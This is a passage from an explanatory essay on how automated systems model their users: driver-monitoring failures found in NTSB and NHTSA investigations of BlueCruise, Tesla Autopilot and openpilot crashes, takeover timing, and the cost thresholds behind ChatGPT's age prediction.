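A driver monitoring system can have the same weakness if it counts data from a distracted driver the same way as data from an attentive one. The clearest evidence comes from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two crashes eight days apart. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways.

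BlueCruise monitors attention with a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the front windshield, the instruments or the central screen, and counts only the front windshield as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. The NTSB considered this an improvement on systems that judge attention solely by a hand on the steering wheel.

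On the night of February 24, 2024, one of these cars, a Ford, hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was traveling at 120 km/h. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

The driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. He spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software, which also rated his attention from his gaze over time, classed him as attentive throughout these 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

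The car had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. Both warnings stopped when he looked up. But the 5-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking forward for at least 0.2 seconds, no matter how long he had looked away before that.

Under this rule, a driver could look at a screen for 1.6 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat the pattern for the whole trip. The driver's eyes would be off the road 89% of the time, but the timer would never get past 1.6 seconds. Even a driver who looked away for 4.8 seconds between glances that short, and so watched the road for only 4% of the trip, would never get a warning.

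The rule is flawed because a driver can glance at the road without taking in what is there. In laboratory experiments that the NTSB cites, people who briefly viewed traffic scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A stopped car on an empty highway at night is similarly unexpected.

The driver's glances contained better evidence than the timer used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an attentive driver's looks at the road are shorter than half a second, compared with 60% for a driver who is busy with a screen. If the software starts with a 0.95 probability that the driver is attentive, one short look lowers it to 0.76, a second to 0.35 and a third to 0.08. The quadcopter used the same calculation. Ford's timer instead treated each short look as proof that the driver's attention had returned. The camera had measured the driver's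 gaze well enough to expose this error, but the timer's rule ignored the pattern of repeated short looks.

### A phone in the line of sight

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E using BlueCruise hit the second car at 117 km/h and killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one standing on the road and the other getting out of his car.

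This time, the monitoring system recorded that the Ford's driver looked through the windshield for the entire 5 seconds before the crash, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a single image from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before the crash, showed her left hand around a dark object with a straight edge, apparently a phone resting at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tested this explanation in a parked Mach-E. They matched the position of the seat, steering wheel and driver to the image, then asked a volunteer to look at various points with and without a phone in his hands. When he looked at the top of the bare steering wheel, the software correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, the software placed his gaze on the front windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

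The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but cannot identify what the driver is looking at. A more sensitive timer would not have helped, because the software did not detect any time when the driver's gaze was off the road. A Bayesian update would not have helped either if its only evidence was gaze direction and both hypotheses predicted the same direction. The system needed another kind of evidence, some of which the camera had captured in its image of the driver's hand.

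Investigators could not confirm that the driver was reading her phone because they never got access to it. Her call records show only that she was not talking or texting at the time. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using the phone and that the monitoring system would have allowed it without a warning.

### What else went wrong

Better monitoring might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The camera system was designed to detect distraction, not drunkenness. She was also driving about 43 km/h over the 72 km/h limit in a work zone. At the limit, she would have had nearly 8 seconds of clear view instead of 5, although a car that swerved just ahead of her may have shortened that time.

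Ford's speed-limiting feature could have slowed the car, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow up to 32 km/h over the limit. The NTSB named this as a contributing cause. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the stopped Honda's location as a contributing cause and thought that the Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication, and the NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise.

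Automatic emergency braking also failed to activate, though it was on in both cars. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. It had also designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 105 km/h (65 mph), because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and braking suddenly for them endangers the traffic behind. Ford considered its approach consistent with the rest of the industry.

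This reasonably defends the braking system, but it makes the monitoring failure more serious. When the car cannot be relied on to stop for a stationary vehicle at high speed, the driver is the only remaining protection, so an error about the driver's attention matters most then. The owner's manual did not mention the 105 km/h cutoff, so even a careful driver might not have known when to be most alert.

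### How anyone finds a shared error

A mistaken rule in a car's software affects every car that runs it. According to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, drivers covered a billion hands-free miles within five years of the system's launch. Most drivers whose short glances reset the timer would never have known about the error, because its only sign was a missing warning. A manufacturer therefore has to look for such errors in its data, and crashes are the most important cases to examine.

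Ford did not know about either crash when it happened. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners that Ford employees monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB contacted the company. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but the programs that collected data on BlueCruise did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The Philadelphia car also automatically tried to call emergency services, but the call did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

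Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was active in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company can only report the crashes it hears about. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and about nine other manufacturers had each reported fewer than 10. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported through wireless data from its cars, while Ford learned of at most two that way.

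Taken at face value, these counts would mean that Tesla's system crashes 70 times as often as Ford's. Differences in the number of cars, the miles driven and the systems themselves may explain part of the gap, but NTSB concluded that manufacturers probably miss many crashes. The database is a poor guide to which system misreads its drivers most often, because a company that detects crashes well can look worse than one that learns of them from internet forums.

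Even a reported crash may reveal little. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored road images and the automation's status recorded nothing. Ford had to extract and decrypt the gaze data from a separate module, using a tool that is not commercially available. US law does not require cars to record any of this. NHTSA had planned to propose adding data on partial automation to the required crash records, but dropped the plan in 2025.

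The cars' records can also repeat the original error. A search of Ford's data for crashes with inattentive drivers would have missed both of these crashes if it had relied on the software's own ratings for the last 5 seconds. Investigators found the mistakes by looking at less processed evidence, which was the sequence of glances in San Antonio and the photograph in Philadelphia. To check a user model, a company has to keep some of the observations behind the model's conclusions, and this creates a privacy problem when those observations are pictures of people in their cars.

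### Counting glances

Some safety tests already address the weaknesses that the crashes exposed. Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for safety, expects a warning after the driver has looked away for 3 seconds instead of 5. It also expects a warning when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks forward for 2 seconds. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to a driver who repeats the same pattern of glances.

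| Seconds off the road, then on it | Share of time off the road | First warning under Ford's rule | First warning under Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, then 0.2 | 89% | Never | After 11.2 seconds |
| 4.8, then 0.2 | 96% | Never | After 3 seconds |
| 1.6, then 1.0 | 62% | Never | After 16 seconds |
| 1.6, then 2.0 | 44% | Never | Never |

The last row shows that Euro NCAP's rules also have a blind spot, though a much smaller one. A driver who looks ahead for 2 seconds at a time has a far better chance of seeing a stopped car. It is unclear whether these rules would have given the San Antonio driver an extra warning in his last 8 seconds. A single 2-second look at the road after the previous warning would have reset the count, and the surviving data do not rule out such a look.

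Euro NCAP also tests whether a system detects a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hands, and whether drivers can fool it by hanging a weight on the wheel. IIHS nevertheless rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its competitors, so a good score does not guarantee a system will detect a distracted driver.

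The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, with all new cars to follow in July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB finished its investigation in March 2026. In letters sent that April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that count accumulated glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It asked Ford to make the same changes and requested a reply within 90 days. NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and these cover only new vehicles.

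Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next generation of Ford's BlueCruise will handle merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp, but the driver will still have to supervise it. Drivers will then have fewer reasons to take the wheel, so the car will have fewer chances to observe whether they are ready to.

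## Whether a driver can take over in time

Even a monitoring system that never mistook a glance at a phone for a glance at the road would show only where the driver was looking. Partial driving automation also relies on the prediction that the driver will take over in time when the system meets something it cannot handle. No sensor computes this prediction. Designers assume it for every driver and every hazard, and a few seconds often determine whether it is correct.

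### The time budget

The time budget for a takeover is a subtraction:

time to spare = time the hazard is visible − (time to notice it + time to decide what to do + time to act)

If the result is negative, the car hits something before the driver can avoid it. Acting takes time because a car cannot stop at once. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at deceleration a travels as far before stopping as it would have travelled in v/2a seconds at speed v. At 110 km/h, with hard braking of 7 m/s², that is 2.2 seconds.

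Noticing and deciding usually take longer, and they vary far more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on what happens when a car asks its driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages collected in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

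The table shows how fast a car traveling at 110 km/h would hit a stationary obstacle if the driver braked at 7 m/s² after various delays.

| Seconds before the driver brakes | Obstacle visible for 2 seconds | Visible for 5 seconds | Visible for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 84 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 2.7 | 110 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 3.5 | 110 km/h | 62 km/h | Stops in time |
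| 7.0 | 110 km/h | 110 km/h | Stops in time |

The first delay is about the average for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, and the second is the meta-analysis average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, drivers in dense traffic averaged about 3.5 seconds. The longest delay comes from an experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*. Drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the button that ended automated driving and another 3.9 seconds to regain control.

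With 5 seconds of visibility, the average driver stops with less than 4 meters to spare, while a driver who is 0.8 seconds slower crashes at 62 km/h. Takeover times are also skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean, so a system designed around the average gives those drivers too little time.

In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers who had less time to take over responded sooner, but they handled the car more roughly and took over less well. Liang and colleagues note that if the car asks very early, drivers can mistake the request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. They suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, rather than rely on a fixed assumption about drivers.

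### Takeovers without a request

Most takeover experiments measure the driver's response time from a takeover request, but a partially automated car often gives none. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes "silent failures", in which the system misperceives the road and so does not alert the driver. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice both the hazard and that the car is not responding to it.

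Drivers often take over in time. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each showing driver assistance switching off on a real road. They recorded the clips with openpilot, comma.ai software that can either drive a car or log what the factory system does. They selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

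The danger often kept growing after the system switched off. In 2,031 of these events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of the events, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Designers who treat disengagement as the end of the takeover therefore underestimate its length by at least a second.

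Wang and Zhou also asked what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven shortly before the takeover. The model's main input is looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming exceeded what the simulated driver would have allowed, meaning the car was letting a gap close faster than they would.

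This cue arrives late if the obstacle is stationary. At a steady closing speed, looming is 0.1 per second ten seconds before impact, 0.2 at five seconds and 0.5 at two, so most of the increase comes in the last few seconds. The clips also show only takeovers that happened, so they can describe only how people behave when they are supervising. The best evidence about drivers who never stepped in comes from crashes.

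### Crashes with time to spare

NHTSA spent nearly three years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centering feature called Autosteer. It closed the main part of the investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault, or Autopilot not being in use.

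The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer accidentally.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators reached these figures. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, they examined onboard video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, though they had video and logs for some. The evidence on timing comes from the 446 crashes, which were better documented.

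The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver before impact. The last column below applies the earlier calculation, which allows 2.7 seconds to take over and 2.2 seconds to brake from 110 km/h. The column is only a rough guide because the cars were traveling at different speeds.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Time to spare for an average driver |
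|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | At least 5.1 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 0.1 to 5.1 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | Mostly too little to stop |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Too little to stop |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for 5 seconds or more, and an average driver who was watching could probably have stopped. A driver with less time might still have steered around the obstacle or hit it more slowly. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

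Few of the drivers used the time they had. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's monitoring rules at the time. As in the BlueCruise crashes, drivers could pass the car's attention check without paying enough attention to avoid the obstacle.

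These percentages do not measure how often supervision fails. Drivers who braked early mostly avoided crashing and so never entered the sample, which makes late braking look more common than it is among all drivers who faced a hazard. Investigators also judged visibility afterward, knowing where the hazard was. But these limits barely weaken the central finding, since a crash is hard to explain as bad luck when the hazard was in plain view for ten seconds.

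The slippery-road crashes are different because drivers had hardly any time to take over. The car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost its grip. The design relied on a prediction that drivers would not switch on Autosteer in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. When they did, watching the road would have helped only a little.

### A nudge that switched off the steering

In the 111 override crashes, Autopilot mistook a firm enough turn of the steering wheel for a decision to take over the steering, and switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. If the driver had only nudged the wheel, or pulled on it without noticing, the car then kept its speed while nobody steered.

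Of the 55 such crashes in NHTSA's detailed analysis, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. Drivers had so little time because a car can leave its lane quickly. A car 1.9 meters wide in the middle of a 3.7-meter lane has 0.9 meters on either side. At 110 km/h, it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds if it points one degree away from the direction of the lane. That is less than the average takeover time even for drivers who receive a request to take over, and the drivers in these crashes may have believed that the car was still steering.

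Other partially automated systems that NHTSA tested responded to the same input by pausing lane centering while the driver steered, then resuming it automatically. A driver who wanted only a small correction gets lane centering back, and one who wanted to take over completely is already steering and can switch the system off. This design corrects a misreading of the driver's intent even when nobody has noticed it, whereas Autopilot's required the driver to detect the error within a second or two.

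NHTSA also objected that Autopilot resisted manual steering. Drivers had a reason to leave the wheel alone because they had to push against the system and lost its help if they succeeded. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with a system that did a lot of the driving. It compared how the systems behaved but did not include comparable counts of override crashes, so the case for letting drivers steer without resistance or loss of assistance rests more on reasoning than on results. The 55 override crashes caused one recorded injury and no deaths, much less harm than the frontal crashes.

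### The recall and the doubts about its remedy

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. In the filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. NHTSA described this as agreeing with its findings, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla said in the same notice that it did not agree with them.

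NHTSA called it foreseeable that drivers would misuse a system that requires them to watch the road, which means that the designers should have predicted it. The word "misuse" alone suggests that the drivers are at fault.

The remedy was a software update. Its changes, as Teslarati quoted them, included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks of the driver outside controlled-access highways, and suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. Most of these measures are meant to make the original prediction come true. Suspension goes further, because the system stops assuming that a particular driver is fit to supervise when that driver's behavior suggests otherwise.

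On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that had received the update. It adds that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall had not included them.

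In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA described a test of updated and older cars with the cabin camera covered. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency as "unable to identify a difference" in when the driver-attention warnings began. The update had apparently not made the warnings start any sooner, at least with the camera covered.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had the update, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Videos posted online are weak evidence of how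 common this is. Tesla says that both Autopilot and its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

### Warnings that come too late

FSD handles traffic signals and lane changes as well as steering and speed, but the driver still has to supervise it. Since 2021, Tesla has been moving its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view, so that the car can warn the driver instead of failing silently.

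NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which the handover to the driver may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until just before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By the time budget above, an alert one second before impact is almost useless at highway speed, even to a driver who responds faster than average.

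Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. The company's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that EA22-002 had also reached. The agency has a separate investigation, opened in October 2025, into traffic violations by cars using FSD.

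The same questions apply to comma.ai's openpilot, which owners install themselves. NHTSA opened an investigation on September 21, 2026, covering about 30,000 devices that run it. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes involved cars that struck stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot may not have detected the vehicles adequately or responded to them.

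The company had told drivers about this weakness. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report on the case, notes that comma.ai's website lists stationary vehicles in the lane among the things that can impair openpilot's cruise control. The company also limits how hard the software can brake, so the driver is responsible for sudden stops and must always be able to take over at once. A camera in the devices checks drivers for distraction and drowsiness. But comma.ai's marketing, which NHTSA quotes when opening the case, promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention, which would give drivers little practice at taking over.

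Openpilot is open-source, and a company whose software anyone can modify cannot be sure that its safeguards for the driver are still in place. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 running FrogPilot, another developer's modified version of openpilot, hit an empty police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The police car was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. NHTSA has not yet determined what part, if any, the modification played in the crash.

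### Why crash rates are hard to compare

All these cases start from crashes, so they do not show whether partial automation makes driving more or less dangerous overall. It might prevent more crashes than it causes. Raw counts cannot settle this, just as they could not rank the manufacturers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four of them were fatal. Another difficulty is that the federal records available to the public are redacted, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

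Dividing crashes by miles is better but can still mislead. Comma.ai's website, *make driving chill*, gives a total of about 414.6 million miles. Three deaths over that distance would be 0.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the US average for all driving. But that average includes city streets, old cars and drunk drivers without any driver assistance. The company's total may also include miles driven before such crashes were being reported, and there may have been more than three deaths.

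Tesla's published figures have similar problems. NHTSA found that the crashes Tesla learns of through wireless data are mostly those in which an airbag or a similar device fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla's published crash rates also generally leave out crashes in which no such device fired. Drivers use Autopilot heavily on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported.

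*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, compared cars of the same model with and without partial automation more carefully, using police records from 17 US states and counting only the types of crash that the technology might prevent. On highways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. This looks like good evidence that the technology works.

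Cicchino found an even larger difference, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one reason, because the difference in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with a simpler system that steers only when the car drifts.

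The study found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which is weaker than showing that it has no effect. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, there were few crashes, and nobody knew whether the automation was on when they happened. In another study that Cicchino cites, individual drivers used a Volvo system for between 0.2% and 65% of their highway miles.

Automatic emergency braking did much better, cutting the Rogues' rear-end crashes on highways by about half. It intervenes briefly in an emergency and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver, so it does not depend on a person staying alert with little to do. In IIHS's summary of the research (2024), its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats."

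### Stopping when nobody responds

A design can also allow for a driver who does not take over. In conditional automation, SAE's Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for such systems on highways in countries that apply it, and the United States does not. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

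Under the regulation, the car keeps driving after it signals the driver to take over. It must make the signal stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin a minimal-risk stop, slowing down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point during the stop. A serious fault in the car can trigger the stop immediately.

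When the limit of what the car can handle is predictable, such as the end of a suitable stretch of highway, the car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 meters during the 10-second wait and another 163 meters while braking at 4 m/s², so the request has to come at least 524 meters ahead. The average driver in the takeover experiments would respond within the first 100 meters. For the minority who respond too slowly, a wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a crash.

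The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available to respond. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 seconds. Partial automation, by contrast, usually assumes the driver is available until the monitoring system detects a sign that they may not be.

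Some partially automated cars also slow down or stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. In many of the Autopilot crashes, nothing triggered such a stop, because the system did not respond to the obstacle and the driver had satisfied the monitoring rules. A minimal-risk stop protects against an unresponsive driver only if the car detects a need to warn the driver.

Stopping can be dangerous too, because a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, especially at night. Cars running BlueCruise, Autopilot and openpilot have crashed into stationary vehicles.

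## Which way a system errs when it is unsure

A system's default action is what it does when it is unsure about the user. For a car under UN Regulation 157, the default is to stop. The regulation allows some needless stops because driving on with nobody in charge is usually worse. Any default action will be wrong for some users, so designers have to decide which mistake is more acceptable.

### The cost threshold

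Suppose a system can take some protective action, such as stopping a car, showing an alert or refusing a request. It can err by protecting someone who did not need it, at a cost of C1, or by failing to protect someone who did, at a cost of C2. Let p be the probability that the person needs the protection. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C1, and not acting has an expected cost of p · C2. Acting is cheaper when

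p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If failing to recognize a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the system should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. About nine out of ten people just above that threshold are adults, and restricting them is justified under this weighting because it protects the one minor. Someone who finds this outrageous disagrees about how bad each error is. Objecting that the system is usually wrong about such people does not answer the argument.

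The rule works only if p is accurate. If a system assigns each user in a group a 0.05 probability of being a minor when 20% of them are minors, it will leave all of those minors unprotected while following the rule. A system with a misspecified user model can make this kind of error with great confidence, as the robot in the peanut example did.

The harm an error does also depends on how easily it can be undone. If a wrongly restricted adult can undo the mistake in a minute, C1 might fall to a quarter of its former value, and the threshold would drop from 0.1 to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03. A designer who makes one kind of error easy to reverse can therefore accept many more errors of that kind.

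### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI applies this reasoning to the ages of ChatGPT users. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, is automatically placed in a teen version. This version limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. It still answers questions and helps with schoolwork, so an adult placed in it by mistake loses fairly little.

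ChatGPT's age prediction system relies on indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Many adults resemble teenagers by these measures. For example, a teacher preparing an eighth-grade algebra lesson asks about much the same things as the students.

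Before OpenAI's age-prediction system existed, its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if there was doubt about someone's age, "we'll play it safe and default to the under-18 experience." The company repeated this policy when it began the rollout in January 2026, and extended it to users about whom it has incomplete information. It did not give the probability at which it considers a user's age in doubt, so outsiders cannot work out how it weighs mistaking an adult for a minor against mistaking a minor for an adult.

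An adult whom the system moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can send Persona, an outside company, a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or, in some cases, both. If Persona confirms that they are an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the same mistake cannot recur. In January, OpenAI promised that misjudged users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore access. According to its current help page, however, adults can verify at any time only if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version. Otherwise, they have to check whether verification is available for their account.

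The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is much harder to repair, because a 14-year-old in the adult version sees nothing missing and usually has no wish to correct the error, despite being best placed to notice it. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* gives teenagers two options if the system is about to remove their protections too soon. They can start age verification in the settings, or select "I'm under 18" when the change happens. Some may do so, but they would have to request the kind of restrictions that a misjudged adult would ask to have removed.

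#### What is known about its errors

The only public figure for how often OpenAI's system mistakes minors for adults is second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the error rate was at one point about 12%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same figure from the same report, along with an estimate of about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would have mistaken about 12 million of them for adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

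A 12% miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the system restricts adults, because a system that treated everyone as a child would miss nobody. The table below assumes 100 million minors and 900 million adults, which roughly fits ChatGPT's total of about a billion weekly users. Apart from the 12%, the error rates are invented. The last two columns give the total harm in millions of units, where one unit is the harm of wrongly restricting one adult.

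| Minors missed | Adults restricted | Total cost if missing a minor is 9 times as costly | Total cost if it is 30 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 198 | 618 |
| 12% | 5% | 153 | 405 |
| 5% | 15% | 180 | 285 |

If missing a minor is 9 times as bad as restricting an adult, the middle setting is best, but if it is 30 times as bad, restricting 90 million more adults to find 7 million more minors is worthwhile. People outside the company need both error rates to judge whether the 12% results from a weak model or a deliberate choice to restrict fewer adults.

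The ratio also depends on what the adult version allows. The Journal reported on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed it, partly because minors would find ways to use it, and the company postponed it indefinitely in March 2026. Allowing erotica would have made it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult, so a threshold suited to the existing product would have been too high for the new one.

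*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes a September 2026 attempt to trigger the system. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and needing their parents' permission, and eventually said they were 13 and in middle school. None of the accounts moved to the teen version.

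The assistant's replies reflected what they had written. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The language model had an accurate picture of the user within the conversation, but this did not change the account's age category. Parents who read such a reply might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on.

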